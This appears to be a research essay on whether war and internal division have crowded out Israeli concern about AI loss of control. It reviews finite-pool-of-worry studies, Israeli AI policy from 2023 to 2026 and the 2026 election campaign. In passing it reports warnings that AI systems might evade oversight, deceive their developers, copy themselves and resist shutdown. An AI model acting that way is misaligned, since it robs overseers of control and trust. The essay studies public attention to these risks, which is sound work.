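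Other surveys also found that Israelis put internal division ahead of Iran. For its *Israeli Society Index for December 2025* (2025), JPPI surveyed 634 Jewish and 200 Arab Israelis on 1–4 December. Polarisation and division within Israeli society was named as the greatest danger to the country by 55 percent, Iran's nuclear programme by 23 percent and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict by 18 percent. Division came first among Jews (59 percent) and Arabs (39 percent), and even on the right, where 48 percent named it and 34 percent named Iran. *United against Iran a phrase Israelis no longer believe*, by Roy Jankelowitz of the Dor Moriah Policy Institute, describes another poll with a similar result.

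The 55 percent figure probably exaggerates how far division outranks war. Rosner and Slepkov offered respondents only three dangers, and "polarisation and division" covers worries that INSS lists as several separate scenarios. In INSS's February survey, 39 percent of the public named internal conflict, harm to democracy or harm to the state's Jewish character as the worst threat, and 42 percent named one of the four military scenarios. Social and security threats are thus about level on INSS's longer list, although Yedidia Stern, JPPI's president, told The Jerusalem Post that the public ranks the social threat higher.

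In the December survey, 69 percent of Israelis thought Iran was still an existential threat to Israel at least to some extent, but only a third as many called its nuclear programme the greatest danger, which put it a distant second. Since people can consider a threat existential without ranking it first, a low rank for AI would not prove that Israelis think it harmless.

Fear of internal collapse is older than this war. In a project that ran from 2018 to 2020, INSS researchers studied five severe threats to Israel's existence, including the disintegration of Israeli society (INSS 2020). A defender of the war explanation could still argue that the war deepens the division. One of the main disputes in 2026 was over drafting Haredim into the army, which matters more when reservists are serving long tours.

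War and domestic conflict together, rather than war alone, may still be crowding out concern about AI. In that case, a ceasefire would not be enough for concern to recover if a bitter election campaign followed it, as happened in 2026.

The index also gives some support to explanations other than a lack of attention. Only 14 percent of Israelis thought the state was poorly prepared for a cyberattack, the lowest figure for any scenario, compared with 64 percent for internal conflict. According to ynet, the analysis that accompanied the index describes technological superiority as a strength that Israel could lose if American support weakened. People who trust the state to handle digital threats and value technology as protection may see little reason to fear AI, even when they have time to think about it.

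## Whether worry about one danger displaces worry about another

Researchers have tested the finite pool of worry mostly on climate change, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Most found that a crisis takes attention away from climate change, but they disagree about whether it also makes people worry less about it.

### From Argentine farmers to the pandemic

Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the term "finite pool of worry" in 1991, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Weber's main evidence that the idea applies to the climate is an experiment with farmers in Argentina. The farmers made the same planting decisions twice and each time rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices on a scale from 0 to 10. The second time, they also received a forecast of a bad growing season. They then worried more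 about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate. The correlation was −0.50 in the first round and −0.47 in the second, where −1 would mean that the two worries always moved in exactly opposite directions. Weber mentions no control group that rated the risks twice without seeing the forecast, so part of the change in ratings between rounds may have come from answering the same questions again.

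The pandemic was a more realistic test, since it frightened whole populations at once. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country was still in a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents even became slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

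But they seem to have talked about it much less. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets from the UK. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of them in the year before the pandemic and in 0.064 percent from March to August 2020, a drop of more than half.

The surveys measured how serious people judged climate change to be rather than how alarmed they felt, and Evensen and colleagues call for measures that focus more on emotion. School climate strikes and Australian wildfires between the two surveys could also have raised concern and hidden a fall in it. But whether respondents had heard of those events did not correlate significantly with how their view of the danger changed.

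In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about their worry and attention. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that people may have a "finite pool of attention", but found little evidence of a finite pool of worry.

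*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early presentation of the project, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. In the news and on Twitter, attention to terrorism and the climate fell, but attention to unemployment rose, presumably because people were losing their jobs in the pandemic. A crisis can therefore draw attention to dangers that seem connected to it. A war fought with AI might increase talk of AI weapons while reducing talk of AI escaping human control.

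### Belief, worry and priority

Another British study, *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022), appears to contradict Evensen and colleagues. It used a large panel that answered the same questions in November 2019 and June 2020. The share naming climate change as the most important issue fell by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on the statistical adjustments.

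Respondents could name only one issue, so this shows a fall in priority, not necessarily in worry. But they also moved almost 0.3 points towards the economy on a 0–10 scale measuring whether they would put growth or the environment first, which the one-issue limit cannot explain. Britons apparently still believed that climate change was serious but became less willing to put it first.

Some researchers treat a loss of attention as evidence of less worry. In *COVID-19, climate change and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh found fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and presented this as support for the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. The drop in tweets is better evidence that attention is limited. Smirnov and Hsieh also linked the pandemic to the emotional content of climate tweets, which is closer to worry, but those tweets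 came only from people who were still discussing climate change.

*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) used panel data from 7,998 people in Norway and found a small but significant drop in climate worry between January 2020 and January 2021, mainly among those born before 1980.

If war has drawn Israelis' attention away from AI takeover, that would be enough to explain why the news, the Knesset and everyday conversation neglect it, and the pandemic studies make this explanation plausible. War could have made Israelis less afraid of AI only if worry about one danger reduces worry about another, and the evidence for that is weaker.

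Worry about AI may be more vulnerable than worry about climate change, though. By 2020 people had been hearing about the climate for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Far fewer people had heard of the risk of losing control of AI by October 2023. Nobody can worry about a danger they have never heard of, so a war that kept the subject out of the news could have stopped worry from forming. Israeli concern would then have grown more slowly than in countries at peace, rather than fallen, and a survey of Israelis alone could miss that.

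### Climate worry in wartime

The invasion of Ukraine seems to have reduced climate worry elsewhere in Europe, at least briefly. *The impact of Ukraine's war outbreak on green preferences in Europe* (D'Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca, 2025) uses a survey that was under way in nine countries when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. It compares people interviewed before the invasion with those interviewed afterwards. Climate worry was about 0.1 standard deviations lower after the invasion, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of worry to the 46th. People also felt less close to green parties, but no less personally responsible for reducing climate change.

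Attention to the war may explain part of this drop in worry. When D'Ecclesiis and colleagues adjusted for how often people in each country searched Google for "Ukraine", the estimated drop shrank by about 23 percent. Adjusting for energy prices shrank it by only about 6 percent, though both figures are imprecise.

The fall may not have lasted. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compared surveys from January and autumn 2022 in a series covering about 27,000 people across the European Union. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 member states and fell in none. The rise was slightly smaller in countries closer to the fighting, so the war may have displaced some worry there. Europe's very hot summer in 2022 may also have raised climate fear enough to hide an effect of the war.

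Experiments have also produced mixed results. *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures* (Rinscheid and Koos, 2023), a survey experiment with 5,438 people in Germany, found that the war's economic effects did not reduce support for climate measures. But *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports that Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning Russian aggression or COVID-19 lowered Europeans' support for climate policy, compared with messages about the climate alone. Both experiments measured policy support, which can change even if worry does not.

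Most of these Europeans were watching a war from a distance, but Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians by telephone in September and October 2023, while their country was at war. Respondents rated the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10, and 52 percent chose 10. About 56 percent of those who chose 10 were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with about 44 percent of those who chose 5 or less. After adjusting for age, sex and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek estimated that the hardest-hit group had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low worry.

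This is the opposite of what would happen if people had a fixed supply of worry, and it resembles the pattern in Israel, where Arab citizens worry more than Jews about security, AI and the climate. But the survey has no pre-war data, so people who worry about everything may have rated the war's effect on them as greater. Some respondents may also choose the top of any scale. Because everyone in the sample lived in a country at war, the comparison cannot show whether the war lowered climate worry across Ukraine.

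### Israelis before and during the Gaza war

One Israeli study did find that worry about a slow danger, climate change, fell. Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman (2024), in *Does Climate Change Worry Decrease during Armed Conflicts?*, surveyed 402 Hebrew-speaking adults in June 2022 and 202 of them again in late March 2024, almost six months into the war. Among those 202, average climate worry fell from 2.50 to 2.24 on a scale of 1 to 5. They also saw climate change as less threatening, with the average rating falling from 3.18 to 2.97, but their environmental habits did not change significantly.

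Worry fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, around three times the drop D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found in Europe, although the two studies used different questions. A war at home might well displace more worry than a war abroad.

But the study is too limited to establish that. It had no comparison group in a country at peace, and 21 months separated the two surveys. The first took place in early summer and the second in early spring, when people think less about heat. Half of the original participants dropped out, and they were on average six years younger than those who stayed.

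The worry scale also mixes worry with attention. Its answers run from "never" to "often", so someone who still feared climate change but thought about it less would score lower. The fall in perceived threat is harder to explain this way, because participants rated threat by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about harm.

Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman found no significant relationship between personal experience of the war and worry about the climate. About a third of the participants knew someone who had been killed, wounded or taken hostage, or had evacuated their homes. If fear and grief used up a limited supply of worry, this group should have worried less about the climate than the others. Constant war news could still have affected everyone about equally, which would again suggest that attention is the explanation.

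Politics may also have contributed. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, describes a survey in which almost half of the public said that anti-Israel statements by international climate groups after 7 October had worsened their view of environmental organisations abroad. Some Israelis may have become less supportive of the climate cause because of who was promoting it, rather than because worry about the war left less room for worry about the climate.

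Although worry was lower, a Ben-Gurion University survey of 1,180 people in June 2024 found that a large majority of Israelis were still concerned about climate change, according to Green Prophet's *Most Israelis concerned about climate change, new survey*. Any drop may be short-lived, since INSS found climate concern about as high after the Iran campaign as before it.

No known study has tested whether war changes Israelis' worry about AI. The surveys by Gillespie and colleagues come closest.

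### Low priority without a war at home

Americans also give AI a low priority, including many who think it likely to cause human extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. The United States had been fighting Iran until April, but few of these voters had come under fire or had relatives called up.

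Voters who expected extinction ranked AI about the same as other voters did. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did rank AI that high. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but any difference is small.

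The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, since a voter can care about many things and name only two. Some people who expect extinction may think it is centuries away. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. That fits Weber's view that experience alarms people more than description does.

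Other US polls produced very different numbers because their questions differed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI in March. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that 80 percent of Quinnipiac's 1,397 respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the technology, but that includes worry about jobs, politics and daily life. When YouGov asked specifically about the end of the human race, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Fewer people told The Argument that extinction was likely, which is consistent because a person can reasonably be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely.

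War outranks slow dangers even in surveys that mostly cover countries at peace, so a low ranking for AI in an Israeli poll would be weak evidence of an effect of war. In an Ipsos survey of 40,000 people in 50 countries, 52 percent put wars and conflicts among their top three concerns and 31 percent chose climate change, according to Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips*. To attribute AI's low profile in Israel to the war, researchers would have to show that Israelis rank AI lower than they would in peacetime.

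### How to detect displacement in Israel

A weekly survey of Israelis could use the method of D'Ecclesiis and colleagues. When fighting broke out unexpectedly, researchers could compare people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after. Each person would separately rate their worry about loss of control over AI, climate change and a few other dangers, and say how often they had thought or talked about each in the past week. If the worry ratings held steady but people thought and talked about these dangers less, the war would have displaced attention but not worry.

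The survey would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two separate groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people. That is about 175 people per group for a fall of 0.3, like the one in Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman's study, and about 1,570 for a fall of 0.1, like the European one. Two rounds of JPPI's May survey, with 749 people each, would have only about an even chance of detecting the smaller fall.

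Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the number needed. If their two answers had a correlation of 0.6, about 630 people would be enough to detect a fall of 0.1. Repeat interviews are feasible even around a surprise attack. *Israeli mental health in the aftermath of the October 7 terrorist attack* reports a survey of 710 Israelis conducted six to seven weeks before 7 October 2023 and again five to six weeks after it. The share with probable anxiety disorder rose from 24.9 to 42.7 percent. Adding one question about AI would have shown whether worry about it rose or fell as general anxiety increased.

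A panel in a country at peace should answer the same questions on the same dates. Researchers could then subtract the change abroad from the change in Israel. If concern rose by 10 points abroad and 4 in Israel, the 6-point gap would be consistent with the war having slowed the growth of concern, even though Israelis had become more worried. Several comparison countries would be better than one because AI news differs between countries.

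An experiment could provide firmer evidence of cause. During a lull in the fighting, researchers could randomly assign participants to read a short report about either the war or a neutral topic. Everyone would then rate the danger of losing control of AI and choose one of several articles to read next, including one about AI. If the war report made people less likely to choose the AI article but didn't change their ratings, it would have displaced attention to AI but not concern about it. The experiment would reveal less during heavy fighting, because the neutral group would be thinking about the war anyway.

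Researchers could also give people in Israel and elsewhere the same plain explanation of how AI might escape human control. If Israelis then became as worried as everyone else, they were probably calmer before because they had not heard the argument, either because war dominated the news or because nobody had made it. If they remained calmer, pride in military AI or a stake in the technology industry would become more likely explanations.

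Newspaper and social media archives could partly make up for the lack of surveys from before the October 2023 attack. Researchers could count how often Hebrew articles and posts mentioned losing control of AI before and after the attack, and compare the trend with that in countries at peace. They should count the number of mentions as well as the share, since more war coverage lowers the share of every other subject even if the amount written about it stays the same.

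## Political attention to AI danger from 2023 to the 2026 election

On 18 September 2023, less than three weeks before the Hamas attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discussed the dangers of AI in a live-streamed conversation in California with Elon Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark heads an institute that had called that spring for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The conversation is the best sign that AI danger was a subject in Israeli politics before the war, which may have driven it out.

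### What Netanyahu said

Much of Netanyahu's worry was about monopoly, a danger that could arise even if every AI system stayed obedient. He said AI was producing trillion-dollar companies almost overnight and concentrating wealth and power in fewer and fewer hands. The investor Peter Thiel had told him that the technology was all about advantages of scale, and therefore monopolies. Netanyahu believed this but thought "we have to stop it at a certain point" to avoid depressing competition.

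Tegmark's book on the future of intelligence led Netanyahu to what he called "the existential question", whether human intelligence will turn into machine intelligence and spread through the cosmos. He said, "I'd like to think we have about six years for that." He may have meant that machines would overtake people around 2029, or just have been putting off a philosophical question. He also wanted the world's powers to talk on the basis of self-interest, which might give people "some degree of control over our future".

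Four days later Netanyahu was blunter in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, which was mainly about Iran and peace with Saudi Arabia. He warned of lost jobs, crime and AI-driven wars, and said that an even greater threat might be self-taught machines one day controlling humans.

He made both sets of remarks in English in the United States, so they are weak evidence of what politicians were discussing at home. In Israel the dominant subject was the government's plan, announced in January 2023, to weaken the Supreme Court. Huge crowds protested against it every week. In July the Knesset passed a law that stopped judges from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. On 12 September, six days before the California conversation, all 15 justices sat together for the first time to hear the challenge to that law.

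The months before the war are a poor baseline for judging how the war affected political attention to AI danger, because the issue was already competing with a constitutional crisis. The prime minister's interest in it may also have come more from the people he was meeting in California than from Israeli voters.

### Policy before and during the war

The AI policy Israel adopted that December owed little to Netanyahu's remarks. According to *Israel's New AI Policy*, Naftali Bennett's government put the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology in charge of AI policy in August 2021. In October 2022 the ministry asked for public comment on a draft in which officials concluded that Israel did not yet need a law on AI. The innovation minister announced the final policy on 17 December 2023, ten weeks into the war.

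The policy is not binding. Each regulator deals with AI in its own field, adjusts its rules to the level of risk, follows leading international rules where possible and prefers soft measures to hard ones. Under its principles, companies should respect rights, avoid discrimination, be transparent and take responsibility for how their systems work. The principle closest to addressing loss of control is that systems should be reliable and safe throughout their life cycle. The first ethical principle includes promoting Israeli leadership in innovation, which the primer calls more of a goal than an ethical principle.

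Officials chose this light approach to AI law a year before the attack, under a different government, so wartime demands on ministers' time do not explain the choice. The primer attributes it to the difficulty Israeli governments have in passing new kinds of legislation quickly, citing the privacy law, which they had been amending piece by piece since 2011.

Funding was also slow to arrive. Experts convened by Tel Aviv University had recommended spending 10 billion shekels over five years, and a forum of research funders had recommended 5.26 billion. The government approved 550 million in 2021 as a first phase, then up to 500 million in February 2023 for the years to 2026. When the new policy came out, the prime minister's office still listed the 2021 budget as unallocated, and a planned centre to advise regulators on AI had no funding. These delays began before the war, though the war may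 have prolonged them.

Israel continued to make international commitments on AI during the fighting, and some dealt with loss of control more directly than its domestic policy did. On 1 November 2023 Israel joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. In May 2024 Israel joined a ministerial statement in Seoul that listed AI systems evading human oversight as a possible source of severe risk.

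On 5 September 2024 Israel was among the first ten signatories of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. (The 57 signatories reported in All Israel News' *Committed to 'responsible innovation and human rights values,' Israel signs global treaty* seem to include every state that helped draft it.) The treaty does not apply to national defence. Deputy Attorney General Gilad Noam argued that Israel had to stay involved in such international processes "despite the current war".

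Noam's remark suggests that officials felt pressure to turn from AI to the war and resisted it. Signing a declaration, though, takes little ministerial time and commits a government to very little. The signatures show that a few officials kept working on AI during the war, but not that ministers or members of the Knesset were worried about the dangers of AI.

The All Israel News report on the treaty also gives a small example of who was raising the alarm. It quotes the Israeli AI entrepreneur Amnon Shashua on how fast the models were improving and how dramatically people's relationship with machines might change, but its call to prevent the harm comes from an American, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

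### The biological rules that stalled

The clearest documented case of the war delaying work on an AI danger involves the use of AI to make dangerous pathogens. A council at Israel's Health Ministry oversees research on such pathogens. David Manheim of ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that works on AI policy and catastrophic risks, spoke at the council's annual seminar about when to worry that people will use AI to do harm.

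The talk led to conversations about updating Israel's laws and regulations on biological risk. In mid-2026 ALTER reported that much of this was "currently on hold because of the war" and that the path forward was uncertain. It still saw chances to help "when the relevant government attention returns". This is very close to what Hilgartner and Bosk's account of limited public arenas would predict.

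ALTER was directly involved, so its report is better evidence than a commentator's impression. But the war interrupted conversations about a possible update, not a bill or a draft regulation. ALTER wants the update and has no obvious reason to invent an excuse, though it does not say which officials were too busy or what they would otherwise have done. The danger is also misuse rather than loss of control.

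ALTER has also been trying to get Israel to iodise its salt, a public-health measure unrelated to AI. It had nominally succeeded, and the regulations were in review, but they too were moving slowly. ALTER blamed the "broader political and governmental situation" and the very slow pace of regulation, and did not mention the war. This suggests that the government might have taken years to act on AI and pathogens even in peacetime.

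The comparison is imperfect because the salt rule had already entered a formal process, which can advance slowly while ministers attend to other things. A new idea needs an official to decide to start work on it, and war may be especially likely to prevent that. If so, war would hold back AI rules more than older business simply because they are new. The "political and governmental situation" in 2026 was also partly a product of the war, so the war may have affected the salt rule too.

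ALTER's other AI work went ahead. It contributed to international standards, including a nearly finished one on human oversight, and pressed for one on generative AI to include loss of control and bioterrorism among the risks organisations consider. It also chose the winner of a prize for AI safety research done in Israel. Foreign funders had tentatively covered its work to the end of 2028. None of this needed the attention of an Israeli ministry. Israel still had people able to raise the issue despite the war, but some of their most direct work on loss of control went into documents drafted by international committees.

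The pause outlasted the campaign against Iran. The work was still on hold according to ALTER's update, which mentions events at the end of June 2026, more than 11 weeks after the ceasefire of 8 April. But fighting continued elsewhere. The Israeli army announced on 18 June that a reservist had died in combat in southern Lebanon.

### AI returns as national power

AI became a political subject after the ceasefire, mostly as a source of national strength. On 17 June, Bennett, who was running against Netanyahu as leader of the Together party, announced an advisory committee on AI. Its members included Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, and Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade.

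Naftali Bennett formed an AI committee to boost Israel's technological edge and make the country a regional and global leader, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett forms AI committee to shape Israel's tech policy*. The committee would also examine the "challenges" that AI poses to the economy, society and security. These could include loss of control over AI, but Bennett's office did not mention it.

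Ynet's *Israel's first AI prime minister*, an opinion article published the day before, makes the crowding-out claim openly. It predicts that Israelis will vote on Gaza, Lebanon, Iran, the drafting of Haredim and the cost of living, and argues that this hides the question of whether Israel will build enough computing power, electricity supply and industry to keep up in AI. Even this writer, who thought war was distracting Israelis from AI, was worried about losing a race.

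On 9 August, Netanyahu launched the National AI Program with the head of a recently created AI directorate. He promised to make Israel a "global superpower" in AI and warned that countries that don't move fast will "simply be left behind" (Israel National News, *Netanyahu launches national AI program*, 2026).

In 2026 he was still interested in AI and still expected it to change the world very quickly. In California in 2023 he had treated that speed as a reason for the great powers to talk about control, but he now treated it as a reason for Israel to hurry. War does not seem to have simply used up his attention, since he would then have had less to say about AI of any kind.

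Netanyahu may have held both views all along, though. He had good reason to mention existential questions when sitting next to Tegmark, and to avoid them when launching a government programme in front of the officials who had to carry it out.

### The September argument over extinction

In September 2026, a widely publicized argument abroad about human extinction from AI tested whether Israeli politicians would respond to the subject. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

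Axios reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing. *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026) describes a bill from a Republican and a Democrat that would make developers install "kill switches", though none of the many bills on rogue AI had gained real momentum.

The argument reached Israeli readers within days. Shulman's article appeared in the English edition of Israel Hayom, a large daily, on 10 September. It drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal and mentioned only American politicians. Maariv, another daily, covered the story in *אזהרה אחת הספיקה* (2026), under a headline about America beginning to fear extinction by AI. It noted that experts still regarded extinction as a minority view. The Haredi site Kikar HaShabbat ran its article on the "AI apocalypse", *אפוקליפסת הבינה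 המלאכותית* (2026), in its world news section.

Some Israelis took up the argument. In *האיום הקיומי של הבינה המלאכותית והקשר לאיום הקיומי של משבר האקלים* (2026), published on the media-watch site The Seventh Eye, Shuki Taussig looked for lessons for AI in how the world has dealt with climate change. A commentary on the news site Zman Yisrael, *ה־AI לא צריך לחשוב כמו אדם כדי להכחיד את האנושות* (2026), warned that AI systems might deceive their developers, copy themselves and resist being shut down just to finish a task.

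Uzi Haddad of the Jerusalem College of Technology was sceptical in Israel National News' *Israeli AI expert shatters scariest doomsday scenarios* (2026), suggesting that the real danger may lie in what happens to people rather than in machines turning against them.

Israeli readers could also read about AI danger without waiting for an American scare. On 7 August, two days before Netanyahu launched the National AI Program, ynet ran a feature on loss of control, *הסיוט הגדול של עידן ה-AI מתחיל להתממש*. Tal Shahaf (2026) interviewed people for the feature at Irregular, a company founded by Israelis that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The headline quotes a warning that "we are approaching a dangerous point".

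The Israeli press covered the risk of human extinction from AI even during a war and an election campaign. A handful of articles can't show how much coverage there was, or whether there would have been more in a quieter year. But they do show that any politician could have taken up the subject six weeks before the vote, and no party leader is known to have done so.

Leaders of several major countries spoke about the dangers of AI at that month's UN General Assembly, where AI was one of the most prominent subjects, according to *עצרת האו"ם* (2026) in the trade magazine People and Computers. Many countries have no leading AI company to regulate, so the lack of one cannot fully explain the silence in Israel.

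The calendar may partly explain the lack of a parliamentary debate in September. The Jewish holidays began on 11 September, the day after Shulman's article, and the Knesset seldom debates much in the weeks before an election. The lack of a debate that month is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it would have been in, say, June.

### AI in the campaign

Voters encountered AI in the campaign mostly through fake pictures and videos. In July, critics accused Netanyahu of mocking Eisenkot's son, a soldier killed in Gaza, in an AI-generated advertisement. Netanyahu's party, Likud, then replaced the young man in the video with a woman, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* (2026).

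By the end of August the business daily Globes had started a regular column on AI in election propaganda. The first column, *אין תקציב לקמפיין הבחירות? יש בינה מלאכותית* (2026), found that Likud and Eisenkot's party, Yashar, were using AI most that week. Two videos suspected of being AI-made had already been brought before the Central Elections Committee and then taken down. The Straits Times' *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026) describes both camps using inflammatory clips and slogans in the last days, with AI-made images among the tools used to portray rivals as weak, dangerous or disloyal.

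In the Israel Internet Association's August survey of 1,005 people, 71 percent had come across false information about the election, but one in four was considering using AI tools to help decide how to vote, Ynetnews reports. The association warned that chatbots can be out of date or invent facts. Parties and officials had an obvious reason to address these concerns about accuracy and honest elections before polling day, but they had no such deadline for addressing loss of control over AI.

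The leaders' closing appeals were about issues other than AI. *'Why vote for me?'* (Azulay, Karni and colleagues, 2026) collected them two days before the vote. Netanyahu asked for a mandate to destroy "the existential threat from Iran", and called this the only question in the election. Bennett listed military service, the cost of living, education, security and Israel's international standing as the fields in which Together had detailed plans. He did not list AI, although he had set up a committee on it four months earlier.

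Party platforms have more room for detail than closing appeals, which are only a few paragraphs long. In October, People and Computers reviewed the platforms of the parties likely to enter the Knesset for what they offered the technology industry. It conceded at the start of its article, *בחירות 2026* (2026), that the campaign was about 7 October, the drafting of Haredim and whether Netanyahu should stay.

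No known party platform or Knesset debate from the campaign deals with the risk of human extinction from AI, but a full search of the platforms and the parliamentary record could find one. There is also little sign that jobs lost to AI were a major theme.

Turnout on 27 October was 77.9 percent. Likud came first with 27 seats, followed by Yashar with 21 and Together with 12, according to Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026). Neither Netanyahu's bloc nor the main opposition reached the 61 seats needed for a majority, and the Arab-led parties won a record 19 seats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026*.

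Two days after the vote, People and Computers called the result a deadlock and urged the next government to make high-tech its top priority. Even in the technology press, it was more natural to ask what the government should do for the industry than what harm the industry might do to the public.

### Whether attention followed the fighting

If war displaced political attention to AI danger, officials should have done least about it when the fighting was heaviest and more once it eased. The record runs almost the other way:

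| Date | What happened | State of the war | Main AI danger or worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Netanyahu speaks in California and at the UN | Not yet begun | Monopoly, AI-driven wars, loss of control |
| November 2023 | Israel joins the Bletchley Declaration | Heavy fighting in Gaza | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |
| December 2023 | Innovation minister announces the AI policy | Heavy fighting in Gaza | Discrimination, lack of transparency, unreliable systems |
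| May 2024 | Israel joins the Seoul ministerial statement | Fighting in Gaza and with Hezbollah | Severe risks, including AI evading oversight |
| September 2024 | Israel signs the Council of Europe treaty | Fighting in Gaza and with Hezbollah | Harm to rights and democracy |
| Mid-2026 | ALTER reports that work on biological rules is on hold | Ceasefire with Iran, fighting in Lebanon | Biological misuse |
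| August 2026 | Netanyahu launches the National AI Program | Ceasefire with Iran | Falling behind other countries |
| September–October 2026 | Election campaign | Ceasefire with Iran | Fakes and smears |

Israel made its most explicit official statements about the risk of losing control of AI in the first eight months of the war, probably mainly because Britain and South Korea held AI summits then. Since other countries set the timing, the statements are a poor measure of how much Israeli politicians cared, but they do show that the state could still attend to the subject during heavy fighting.

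Politicians' silence on AI danger after April 2026 is only weak evidence against the idea that war displaced the issue, because the election campaign took up most of the lull in fighting and Netanyahu campaigned on finishing the war with Iran.

A simple shortage of political attention does not easily explain the low profile of existential AI risk in Israel. Between 2023 and 2026, during a long war, AI gained a directorate, a national programme and an opposition committee. Politicians focused on how AI could increase the country's power and prosperity. The war may have changed what they wanted from AI, by making military and economic strength seem more urgent, rather than leaving them no time to think about it.

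The biological rules remain the best evidence for displacement, and what happens to them next can help test it. If work on them resumes as soon as the fighting stops, even under a caretaker government, ALTER was probably right to blame the war. If it resumes only under a new government, along with work on the salt rule, political paralysis would be the better explanation. If a stable government in a quiet year finishes the salt rule but still does not return to the biological rules, war was probably never the main obstacle.

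## Military AI, the Gaza war and Israel's view of itself

Israeli politicians who present AI as a source of national power draw on a doctrine as old as the state. In 1948 David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, said that Israel's endurance depended on "our qualitative advantage, our intellectual and moral superiority". The Arab armies were larger, so Israel had to plan and behave better. The idea also had roots in the story of the Maccabees, Jewish rebels who fought a stronger enemy in the second century BCE.

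*The IDF's Cult of Technology*, in American Affairs, recounts how officers in the 1990s began to look for the army's "qualitative edge" in equipment rather than in soldiers' minds and morals. In 1997 Major General Isaac Ben-Israel, who soon afterwards headed the country's defence research agency, advised the army to invest where it already led, as in intelligence and air power, and to draw its enemies into fighting there. He advised against spending money to catch up where they were stronger. By 2020 two officers were arguing in an army journal that "digital superiority is measured in relation to ourselves" and that an army with up-to-date technology would be ready for any enemy.

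Technology also eased a conflict within Israeli society. By the 1990s, according to American Affairs, well-off Israelis were less willing to serve in combat, and the public had become more sensitive to casualties and more critical of the army's conduct. Unmanned weapons were meant to protect soldiers and precise ones to spare civilians, so Israelis could think of their country as both liberal and militarily strong.

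People who see AI this way may hear a call to slow it down as a call to weaken the army. But security experts can hold this doctrine and still consider AI's dangers. In the INSS memorandum *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, Antebi (2021) describes AI as crucially important to the country and devotes a chapter to general AI. The memorandum warns of unreliable systems, results that nobody can explain and a "hyperwar" that could destabilise international relations.

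More than two years before the war, Antebi, an Israeli security researcher, recommended that Israel write an ethics code for military AI, decide which systems must stay under human supervision, and favour AI that supports people over AI that replaces them until the technology has proved safe. These recommendations are partly about human control, but their concern is reliable and lawful equipment rather than machines that resist their operators.

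### How Gospel and Lavender work

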